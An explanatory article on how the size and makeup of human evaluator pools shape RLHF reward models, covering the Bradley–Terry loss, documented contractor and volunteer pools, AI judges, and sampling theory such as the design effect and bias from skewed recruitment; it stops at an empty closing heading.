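# Effects of a small or unrepresentative pool of evaluators on learned reward models

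## How evaluators' judgements become a reward model

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. Developers of AI systems use reward models because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can read two answers and pick the one they prefer. The developers collect many of these choices, fit the reward model to them, and then train a language model to give answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the choices are called evaluators, and those whose choices are used for one reward model are its evaluator pool. A pool of forty people can shape what a system tells millions, so the pool's size and membership matter.

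*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a pattern most later systems follow. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices, so a few dozen people can produce a very large dataset. Companies still collect such choices, now as one of several inputs to training. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 describes engaging workers through outside platforms for "preference selection" and training the model towards the values in a written constitution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials for the last phase of training.

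### The Bradley–Terry loss

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions and whose customers judge the answers. Suppose a student asks how to get ready to apply. One answer opens with the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and the other with advice on the application essay. Students from poorer families want to hear about the grant, which students from richer families have no use for. An evaluator reads both answers and picks the one about the essay. The company stores this choice, called a preference label, as three pieces of text: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

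The reward model starts out giving both answers more or less arbitrary scores. Training adjusts its internal parameters to make a quantity known as the Bradley–Terry loss as small as possible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write it in this form:

Loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the evaluator preferred, y⁻ is the answer the evaluator rejected, and r(x, y⁺) is the reward model's score for the preferred answer. Σ sums over every label in the dataset, exp is the exponential function and log is the natural logarithm. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. A label adds 0.69 to the loss if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer is two points ahead, and 2.13 if it is two points behind. Training on a label therefore raises the preferred answer's score and lowers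 the rejected one's, with a weaker effect once the preferred answer scores higher.

The formula assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the labels. For a pair that many people have judged, the best-fitting gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds. If 80 of 100 labels favour the essay answer, the gap is log(80/20), or about 1.39. If 60 do, it is about 0.41. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels determine only the differences between scores.

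Beyond counting evaluators' votes, a reward model is useful because it scores answers nobody has judged. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a number. The network turns each prompt and answer into a few thousand numerical features and computes a weighted sum of them. All answers share the same weights, so a label on one pair changes the scores of others. Labels against the grant answer may well lower the scores of answers about scholarships too. Halpern and colleagues identify three generalisations of this kind: to new answers, to new prompts, and from the evaluators to a broader population of users. Developers can test the first two by showing fresh answers and prompts to their existing evaluators, but they have to recruit other people to test the third.

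### Training the language model on the scores

In the final step the developer trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Without the penalty, the language model would tend to exploit flaws in the reward model. Under ideal conditions the best possible result has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

The left side is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x. The term π_base(y | x) is the probability before this step, and ∝ means "proportional to", so one multiplies the two factors for each possible answer and rescales the results to add up to one. The starting model has usually had some training on sample answers already, and its existing tendencies remain in the formula through π_base. The number β sets the strength of the training. At β = 0 the probabilities don't change, and as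 β grows, they shift towards the highest-scoring answers.

Take the gap of 1.39 from above, and suppose that the base model was equally likely to give either answer. At β = 1 the trained model gives the essay answer 80% of the time, the same share as in the labels. At β = 3 the odds become 4³, or 64 to 1, and the grant answer all but disappears, with a probability below 2%. Real training only approximates this formula, but the arithmetic shows why Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in the scores can grow at this stage. (Readers who go to the original papers should know that many of them, InstructGPT's included, use β for the strength of the penalty, so that a larger β there means less change.)

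*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular shortcut, DPO, which skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself. DPO uses the same labels, but its reward is implicit in how far training has raised or lowered each answer's probability relative to the base model.

### Disagreement as noise

Developers pool the labels without recording which evaluator gave each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the evaluator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. In the college example, family income decides which answer a student prefers, but the data doesn't include income.

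Two different situations can produce the same labels. In the first, the essay answer is better for all students, and each has a one-in-five chance of picking the wrong answer through haste or confusion. In the second, four students in five always want the essay answer and the fifth always wants the grant. If each evaluator judges the pair once, both situations yield an 80–20 split and a reward gap of 1.39. Standard practice assumes the first situation. Liu and colleagues describe this assumption as one latent preference mechanism shared by all evaluators, which makes a dissenting label a noisy measurement of a common truth. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that no single reward function can represent a diverse society and that the majority wins under current techniques. They cite earlier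 projects in which people agreed with one another on only 63% to 77% of comparisons.

Some disagreement between evaluators is noise, because people misread answers or click the wrong button, and a factual question has a correct answer that they can miss. But *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that most disagreement has other causes. The researchers obtained the individual judgements from two datasets in which several evaluators had judged each pair of answers. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then examined samples of these pairs by hand and traced over 75% of the disagreements to matters of taste or vague prompts. For instance, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, and evaluators differed over whether they preferred the 356-word answer or the 53-word one. The 75% is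 a rough figure, because the samples were small and the coders agreed with each other only moderately.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on these datasets. Developers often keep only the majority label, the choice that most evaluators made, and a reward model trained on majority labels cannot learn that a pair was close. But even when training included every individual label, the models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs that divided evaluators as on pairs where they agreed. The log-odds arithmetic would suggest a weaker preference on divided pairs. The results were probably worse because the test used new pairs, where the model has to infer from the text alone that people would disagree.

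Many datasets do not permit even this much analysis, because a pair with only one label cannot show whether evaluators disagree. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT were judged by only one contractor each, for cost reasons. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, observe that the major public preference datasets either have one evaluator per item or merge several judgements into one.

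All of this would apply even if every college applicant in the country supplied a label. The loss would still combine their conflicting choices into one score per answer, and so would act as a voting rule, whether or not anyone had chosen it as one.

### Evaluators, target population, users and others affected

Whether a pool of evaluators is too small or has the wrong mix depends on whom it is meant to represent, and several groups are easy to confuse. Evaluators are the people whose judgements become training data. The target population is the people whose preferences the reward model should represent. Users are the people who type questions into the system. Other people never use the system but are affected by it.

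Ouyang and colleagues were unusually frank about whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. The evaluators were contractors, who had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom were admitted from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. The customers' interests could differ from those of their own end users. For example, a business might want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

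Unlike the other groups, the target population has to be chosen and can't be found by observation. Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, where researchers define the population before recruiting anyone. Theoretical work often treats each evaluator as a random draw from the target population, but OpenAI selected InstructGPT's contractors with a screening test. Recruiting evaluators from among the users is not enough to represent the target population. The imaginary admissions company recruits this way, and its customers are mostly well-off. If it means to serve all applicants, its pool matches its users but not its target population.

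### Small pools and skewed pools

A small pool has few distinct people, however many judgements each gives. A skewed pool has a different mix of groups or views from the target population. A pool can be small, skewed, or both.

Suppose that 40% of all applicants come from low-income families, and that the company picks ten applicants at random as evaluators. It should expect four from low-income families, but about one time in six it will get two or fewer. With a thousand random evaluators, a share of 20% or less would almost never occur. Now suppose that the company recruits from its customers instead, of whom only 20% come from low-income families. Even with ten thousand evaluators, the low-income share would be very close to 20%, half the share among applicants. If every student votes by income, the score gap is 0.41 under the true mix and 1.39 under the customers' mix. At β = 3, with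 the same even-handed base model, the grant answer would keep about 23% of the chatbot's probability under the true mix, but less than 2% under the customers' mix.

More labels from the same people help with neither problem. Another thousand judgements from each of the ten evaluators would show more precisely what those ten prefer and average out their careless mistakes, but the pool would still consist of the same ten people with the same incomes. The size of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how many people labelled it.

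Extra labels from the same people can also teach a reward model about those people in particular. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model 25 times, leaving out different evaluators each time, and checked how much better it predicted a person's choices when that person's labels were in the training data. In a dataset with about 770 people and 137,000 comparisons, evaluator traits were among the strongest predictors of this difference. Most of the effect came from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a separate wave of recruitment. The model did markedly worse on their choices when it had not trained on their own labels. In another dataset, with 1,400 people, evaluator traits mattered only modestly. The experiment illustrates how a model can learn about its particular evaluators, but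 it does not measure the harm from repeated labelling because it did not vary the number of labels per person.

InstructGPT offers some reassurance about small pools. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training groups. A drop of less than three points is a good result for such a small team. But the test provides very little evidence about unrepresentative pools, because all the contractors had come through the same hiring process and worked to similar instructions. People whom that process never reached were missing from all five groups.

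## Records of who the evaluators were

To study how a pool of evaluators affected the scores, it helps to know first how many people were in it, how the developer chose them, where they came from and how many of the labels each gave. The developers of some early and influential systems published part of this information.

### From one researcher to forty contractors

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained reward models for simulated robot tasks and Atari games. Evaluators watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the clip "in which better things happen". Contractors made these comparisons for most tasks, taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers ran short of time for two of the robots, Reacher (an arm that has to touch a dot) and Cheetah (a two-legged runner). One researcher therefore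 supplied all the feedback for these reward models, about 700 labels per task.

Using a single evaluator did little harm here because the tasks had right answers. The written instruction for Cheetah was that the robot should move to the right as fast as possible, and the researchers could check the result against the simulator's own reward. Still, the Hopper robot learned unevenly because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. In the Atari games, human labels often worked slightly less well than simulated ones, and the researchers suspected inconsistency between contractors as one cause. They also taught Hopper to do backflips, using 900 of their own labels and less than an hour of work. The simulator had no reward for backflips, so the researchers' judgment was the only standard. Most questions that people ask a chatbot are more like the backflip task, because judging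 the answers depends more on the evaluator.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues describe a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers measured how often the results matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The last question was a substitute for hiring by demographic traits, which OpenAI could not legally do. The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement and a grade of 6 out of 7, but made the final choice subjectively.

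A test of this kind removes careless people, but it also removes careful people whose taste differs from the researchers', and an agreement rate does not show which kind of person was removed. The contractors who passed the test still agreed with one another less often (on 72.6% of comparisons) than a separate group whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the test (77.3%).

Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of evaluators small to make close communication easier, and called it "clearly not representative" of the people their models would affect. They learned about its members through a voluntary, anonymous survey with 19 respondents. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, or four people, and Americans made up 17%. About nine in ten respondents had a university degree, and none was 65 or older.

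Writers who repeat such numbers tend to leave out the sample size. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) write in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals make up half of OpenAI's crowd workers, citing an intermediate source. The claim is probably based on those eight people.

### Anthropic's most active workers

The number of evaluators in a pool is not very informative if a few of them do most of the labeling. The clearest example is Anthropic's early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). People chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one version of the task they chose the more helpful reply, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose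 the more harmful one. This produced about 160,000 comparisons.

Anthropic first recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "Masters" qualification. The researchers then read conversations by the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who accounted for about 80% of the data. They kept working with those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They did not screen for agreement, and when they later compared their own choices with the workers', the two matched only about 63% of the time.

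The 80% describes the data at the time of that selection. Bai and colleagues do not give the corresponding figure for the finished dataset. They also report that about 80% of the datasets came from Mechanical Turk rather than Upwork, where Anthropic also hired, but that figure measures the split between sites. The later data was probably concentrated too, because Anthropic ended up with around 30 "select" workers, about half from each site, and the roughly fifteen from Mechanical Turk usually gave 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week.

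Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers per task, which rewarded quick conversations, and Upwork contractors by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers also tended to opt in to more work. Because each comparison counted equally in training, the way Anthropic paid evaluators partly determined whose preferences counted most.

One can put a number on concentration by squaring each person's share of the labels, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total. If everyone contributes equally, the answer is simply the number of people. Suppose that 20 people split 80% of the labels evenly and another 115 people split the rest. The pool has 135 members, but the formula gives about 31. (The 115 is borrowed from Anthropic's survey of its less regular workers, and the even split is an assumption, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for the real dataset.)

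Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking, but the group of twenty was small. Its members also came from few places. Anthropic had tried international workers but judged their data to be of considerably lower quality, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 19 were White, one was Black and one was Hispanic, and nobody was over 54. Among the 115 general workers who answered, 94 were White and one was Hispanic.

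According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), all the participants who evaluated DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as a first language, and 81% were White.

### Thirteen thousand volunteers

OpenAssistant tried to avoid relying on a small paid pool by asking the public to contribute. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked messages in 35 languages. This pool had more than 300 times as many people as InstructGPT's.

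Kilcher and colleagues show in a chart that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, and they warn that these users' values and interests are probably over-represented. The website may have encouraged heavy use by awarding points for completed tasks and displaying daily, weekly and monthly leaders. English and Spanish dominated the dataset. The project had started among English-speaking programmers, and prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning had publicised it. Although anyone could contribute, the people who did were those who had heard of the project and liked this kind of task.

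The usual description of these volunteers, 89.1% male with a median age of 26, comes from a survey that the organisers announced on the chat platform Discord and that about 2% of the volunteers (270 people) answered. Kilcher and colleagues point out that the survey could only reach people who were on Discord around that time, and that active contributors were more likely to respond. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the average volunteer. But because active contributors also gave more of the labels, it may better reflect who gave the average label, which matters more for a reward model.

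| Pool | People | Survey answers | Men | Age | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | about 40 | 19 | 50% | 74% under 35 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Anthropic, select workers | about 30 | 28 | 54% | 46% under 35 | Bai and colleagues |
| Anthropic, general workers | not given | 115 | 47% | 25% under 35 | Bai and colleagues |
| OpenAssistant volunteers | over 13,500 | 270 | 89% | median 26 | Kilcher and colleagues |

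OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers to rank replies by how well they followed the project's rules, with accuracy and helpfulness first, and not by personal belief. A volunteer who disliked a reply but thought it followed the rules was supposed to rank it highly, and no survey of volunteers would reveal that. Several people ranked each set of replies, and the organisers merged the rankings with an established voting method called ranked pairs. The record should therefore include the instructions and the merging rule as well.

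### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

All of these pools were used for systems that have long since been replaced. Outsiders have little evidence about whether a 2026 chatbot also relies on forty contractors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 and Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro mention human preferences briefly, but don't include how many evaluators there were, which countries they came from or how they were screened.

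Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, writes that developers have to decide how many evaluators they need, what qualifications to require, whether to draw evaluators at random, and whether to drop someone who gives too many unexpected answers. Coyne finds that the reasons developers give for these decisions in technical reports are often partial, implicit or missing. Lodoen and Orchard conclude that users have no way of knowing who the evaluators were or what their biases might be.

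Newer sources of labels, such as hired experts, make the question harder to answer. If the task is to say which of two explanations of a drug interaction is correct, a pharmacist's label is worth more than a random person's. Coyne argues that evaluators whose labels serve as evidence about facts should have the relevant expertise, and that a developer may even exclude people who lack it. But a pool of pharmacists is highly educated by design. A pharmacist who knows which explanation is correct may also prefer a longer and more technical one, and a single preference label combines both judgements. A reader would need to know how many experts there were, which prompts they labelled, and what they had to judge.

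Another source is the product's own users. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT shows a user two responses and asks which is better. They presume that OpenAI uses these choices to train a future reward model, which is plausible, but the screen does not prove it. If a company does train on such choices, it could have far more evaluators than any contractor team. The pool would still exclude people who don't use the product or don't bother to answer, and users who answer more often would count for more. OpenAssistant's experience suggests that who answers and how often could both be very uneven. The company might know a user's country and language from the account but nothing about their income or education.

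Researchers outside the large companies sometimes publish much better records. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a project on bringing public opinion into the training of language models, compares its participants with the US adult population. The researchers used the survey platform Prolific to recruit people who matched the country on age, gender and political party, and came close. The gaps were wider on traits they did not match. Hispanic people made up 6% of participants and 19% of the population, Protestants 31% and 46%, and people with at most a middle-school education 1% and 10%. The participants were also more optimistic about AI than the public, which could well affect how they judged an AI system's answers. The participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) skew White, Western and educated, even though its creators set out to recruit a diverse pool.

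### Why one AI judge is a pool of one

A developer can also use a language model instead of human evaluators for some comparisons. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, Constitutional AI, in late 2022. Given two answers and a written principle, a language model picks the answer that fits the principle better, and these choices replace human labels about harmfulness. An AI judge is cheap and fast and isn't subject to boredom, so it can label millions of pairs.

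All of those labels come from one source. In the earlier example, 60% of the college applicants want the answer about the essay and 40% want the one about the grant. With a label from every applicant, the best-fitting gap between the scores is 0.41. If an AI judge labels the pair instead, and picks the essay answer 90% of the time when asked repeatedly, the gap becomes log(90/10), or 2.20. The 90% measures how firmly the judge leans towards the essay answer, not how many applicants prefer it, so more labels from the same judge would not bring the gap closer to 0.41. If the developer sets the judge to give its favoured answer every time, the labels are unanimous, and the loss pushes the scores apart until some other limit in the training stops them.

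The comparison with a single person is imperfect because a language model has learned from the writing of a great many people, and often from many evaluators' labels too, so its choices may be closer to the average person's than those of a randomly chosen individual. An AI judge that picked the essay answer 60% of the time would give exactly the right gap. It is still a pool of one in how its errors combine. An AI judge that favors long answers does so in every pair, whereas in a large and well-chosen human pool, one person's fondness for long answers partly cancels another's dislike of them. Adding a second AI judge helps less if both come from the same base model or learned from the same labels, because they are likely to share many preferences.

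People also influence the judgments that AI judges make. Someone wrote the principles, and earlier evaluators may have shaped the judge's preferences. If forty contractors supplied the labels used to train a judge, their tastes can carry over into reward models whose records list no human evaluators. To trace this, an outsider would need to know which model did the judging, what instructions it had and whose labels went into its training. An AI judge is easier to document than a human pool in one respect, since a developer can publish the exact instructions and let others rerun the same model.

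### Absence from a pool and its effect on the scores

Records of who the evaluators were are most useful for showing who was left out. Nobody outside the United Kingdom gave a judgement for Sparrow, so other countries could influence its reward model only through the base model or through British evaluators' guesses about what people elsewhere would prefer. A record like this can disprove a claim that a pool represents the whole world, without any experiment.

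A group's presence in a survey is harder to interpret than its absence. InstructGPT's survey suggests the pool included Bangladeshis, but four respondents cannot represent a country, and they were English-speaking freelancers who had passed OpenAI's test. The surveys also count people, while the reward model is trained on labels. Suppose half of a pool are women, and 20 members give 80% of the labels in equal shares. If 15 of those 20 are men, at least 60% of the labels come from men, but the survey will still show an even split.

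The surveys also cannot be matched to the labels after the fact, because both OpenAI's and Anthropic's were anonymous. This protected the workers, but it means nobody can use the surveys to check whether, for example, older contractors preferred different answers from younger ones. If the two age groups had the same preferences, the absence of people over 54 among Anthropic's select workers may have made no difference to the scores. Otherwise, the size of the effect would depend on how often the groups disagreed and on which prompts.

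Bai and colleagues found that their reward models' scores predicted their crowdworkers' choices well, especially when the models were trained only on helpfulness. They therefore expected users to prefer the system's higher-scoring answers at a predictable rate, "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". Their survey gives reasons to doubt that older and Hispanic users, among others, meet that condition, but it cannot show how much the scores would have changed if the pool had included more of them.

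## Statistical theory: few people, many labels and the wrong mix

We can use statistical theory to estimate how much a reward model's scores depend on who is in the pool if we assume how preferences are distributed in the population. The simplest case has one prompt, two answers, and people who always know which they prefer.

### Sampling error over people

Suppose that 60% of the target population prefers answer A to answer B, and that a developer draws 20 evaluators at random. On average 12 of them will prefer A, but the number varies from draw to draw. B has a majority in about 13% of draws, and the pool splits evenly in another 12%, so in about a quarter of draws the answer that most people prefer doesn't get a majority. B still has a majority in about 7% of draws with 40 evaluators, about as many as InstructGPT had, and in under 2% with 100.

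The gap a reward model learns between the two scores also varies from pool to pool, even when the pool picks the right winner. In about three draws out of four, between 10 and 14 of the 20 evaluators prefer A. By the log-odds arithmetic, the fitted gap is then between 0 and 0.85, while labels from the whole population would give 0.41. If the developer trains a language model on these scores at β = 3, starting from a base model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model will give answer A between 50% and 93% of the time, compared with 77% using the whole population's labels.

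The typical error in the pool's share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of people. For p = 0.6 this is 11 percentage points with 20 people, 5 points with 100 and 1.5 points with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many people. The formula holds as long as the pool is a small part of the population. It does not depend on the population's size, so 1,000 random people give about as accurate an estimate for a country as for a city.

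### Why 50,000 labels can carry the information of 400

Asking the same 20 people about the same pair again would change none of these numbers. Real evaluators judge many different pairs, so their new labels add some information, but labels from the same person aren't independent. Someone who likes long answers will tend to pick them across prompts, so each new label from that person partly repeats the earlier ones.

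Suppose the developer wants to know how often the population prefers the longer of two answers. Survey statisticians measure the dependence between one person's labels with the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the proportion of total variance that lies between clusters, and here a cluster is one person's labels. ρ is 0 if everyone picks the longer answer at the same rate, and 1 if some people always pick it and the rest never do.

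The design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965, is the factor by which this dependence multiplies the variance of an average. If each person gives m labels, it is

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each label has variance σ² and any two labels from the same person have covariance ρσ², the sum of m labels from one person has variance mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ], because it contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. The sum of m independent labels would have variance mσ², so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative.

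For example, if ρ = 0.05 and 20 people give 2,500 labels each, the design effect is about 126, and the 50,000 labels carry as much information as about 400 independent ones. If 1,000 people give 50 labels each instead, the design effect is 3.45, and the same total is equivalent to about 14,500 independent labels. A developer who treats the 20 people's labels as independent will understate the standard error by a factor of about 11.

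If the population picks the longer answer 60% of the time on average, even a correlation of 0.05 means that individual people's rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. It would be quite ordinary for one evaluator to pick the longer answer 49% of the time and another 71%.

However many labels the 20 people give, together they can never be worth more than 20/ρ, or 400, independent ones. The first 2,000 labels (100 per person) are already worth about 336, and the next 48,000 add only about 60. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) inverts the formula to calculate how many correlated judgements match a given number of independent ones. For a single person with ρ = 0.05, matching 10 independent labels takes 19 labels, matching 19 takes 361, and matching 20 is impossible.

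The ceiling is much lower when an AI judge rates the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings on the VerifyBench benchmark, so ten ratings of an item were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones.

When people give different numbers of labels, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* suggests using the average number as m. This overestimates how many independent labels the dataset is equivalent to when a few people give most of the labels. In the earlier example, 20 people give 80% of the labels and another 115 give the rest. With 50,000 labels in all, the average is 370 per person, and using it as m gives an estimate of about 2,600 independent labels. Adding up the covariances person by person gives about 610.

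### Where the formula fails for a reward model

These calculations depend on four assumptions that are doubtful for a reward model: that the developer drew the evaluators at random from the target population, that different people's labels are independent, that any two labels from one person are equally correlated, and that the goal is to estimate a single average.

Evaluators often work for the same company under the same instructions, which can make their labels more alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the design effect to groups of workers instead of to individuals. If 1,000 workers come in groups of 200, each worker gives one label, and the correlation within a group is 0.1, the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. They chose 0.1 for illustration because nobody has directly measured the correlation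 among RLHF evaluators. The 0.05 used above is also an assumption.

People may also be less consistent than the formula assumes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human preference scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that the typical evaluator treated similar prompts inconsistently. Inconsistency lowers ρ and so raises the effective number of labels. This increase is less encouraging than it sounds, since it comes partly from each label containing more noise.

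The assumption of a single average is the most clearly wrong. A reward model learns a weight for each of its features, and Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a model such as LLaMA 7B. Each weight could have its own ρ. If people hardly differ in their preference for correct arithmetic, 20 careful evaluators can teach the model that weight almost as well as 1,000. If people differ a lot in how much they like bullet points, the weight on bullet points depends heavily on which 20 people the developer hired. So a dataset has no single effective size, and a small pool causes the most error on matters of taste.

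How far a taste spreads depends on how the model generalises. Preferences about the Pell Grant mostly affect answers about paying for college, but a preference for a certain format can affect the score of any answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges rely a good deal on such general features, choosing the more structured of two answers 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Across the features studied, the correlation was +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences. The study traces these biases to the training data in general, not to small pools of evaluators. But it suggests that when 20 people's shared taste gets into the labels, it will also affect scores on prompts they didn't judge.

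Correlation between evaluators' preferences on different prompts also changes how sampling errors are distributed. If those preferences were unrelated, a random pool of 20 would get the wrong majority on about 13% of questions that divide the population 60–40, and the errors would be scattered more or less at random. If one taste determines the answers to all of those questions, the pool tends to get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong.

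### Bias, variance and the flip point

Everything so far concerns random pools, whose errors average out over repeated draws. A skewed pool has an error that doesn't. Statisticians split the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

Expected squared error = bias² + variance

The variance comes from chance in who is recruited, and it shrinks as the pool grows. The bias is the difference between the recruitment method's average result and the true value. It stays the same however many people the developer recruits in the same way.

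The college admissions company from earlier shows how this can change which answer scores higher. Low-income students make up 40% of applicants but only 20% of the company's customers. Suppose the groups are less uniform than before, and 70% of higher-income students and 10% of low-income students prefer the essay answer to the grant answer. Among all applicants, support for the essay answer is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%, so the grant answer should score higher. Among customers, it is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%, so the essay answer scores higher.

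The general rule is easy to derive. Let a be the share of the first group that prefers the essay answer, b the share of the second group that does, and s the second group's share of the pool. Expected support for the essay answer is (1 − s)a + sb. Setting this equal to one half and solving for s gives the flip point:

s* = (a − ½) / (a − b)

Here s* = 0.2/0.6, or one third. Any large pool in which fewer than a third of evaluators come from low-income families will prefer the wrong answer. The true share is 40%, so under-representing the group by seven points is enough to change the result. If both groups preferred the same answer, the mix could not change which answer wins, though it would still affect the gap between the scores.

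The table gives the probability that a majority of the pool prefers the grant answer, which is the right result for the target population.

| Evaluators | Random applicants | Random customers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | 17% |
| 100 | 76% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 99% | under 0.001% |

A small random pool of applicants often gets the wrong answer because 54–46 is a close split, but a larger pool is more reliable. Adding customers has the opposite effect, because a small pool of customers sometimes reaches the right answer by chance and a larger one does so less often. The bias is 12 points, and beyond about 17 customers it contributes more to the squared error than the variance does. Even an unlimited number of customers would give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 17 applicants. At β = 3, the trained model would give the essay answer 72% of the time instead of 38%.

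Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, found an exact formula for the error of any sample average, however the sample came about:

Error = (correlation between opinion and inclusion) × √((N − n)/n) × (standard deviation of opinion)

N is the size of the population and n the size of the sample. The correlation measures whether people with a certain opinion are more likely to end up in the data. Random sampling keeps it around 1/√N, which cancels the N in the middle term. When people select themselves, the correlation can be larger, and the error then depends on the size of the population.

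Meng used a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election to estimate the correlation at about −0.005, meaning that Trump supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference. Meng calculated that, with this correlation, a poll of 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be off by about 2.5 points, making it as accurate as a random sample of about 400. But the usual margin of error for 2.3 million responses would be less than a tenth of a point, so in a close race people would be very confident in a wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." According to *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), the paradox arises because error bars show only the sampling error instead of the total error.

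A sample can't reveal its own correlation, because it contains nobody who stayed out. Meng could calculate the figure for 2016 only because the votes had been counted. Nobody ever counts the whole population's preferences between two chatbot answers, so a developer who wants to know the bias of a large pool has to compare it with a smaller sample recruited more carefully. (If the developer knows which groups are missing, reweighting the labels can remove some of the bias.)

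Bias can come from evaluators' working conditions as well as from who is in the pool. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material could shift evaluators' preferences, for example towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from people in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. This moves the overall share preferring it from 50% to 53%, and the score gap by 0.12. The shift is the same whether or not the evaluators' labels are correlated, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove it. They present this as a hypothesis to be tested, without direct evidence that it has happened in preference data.

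### How many people are enough

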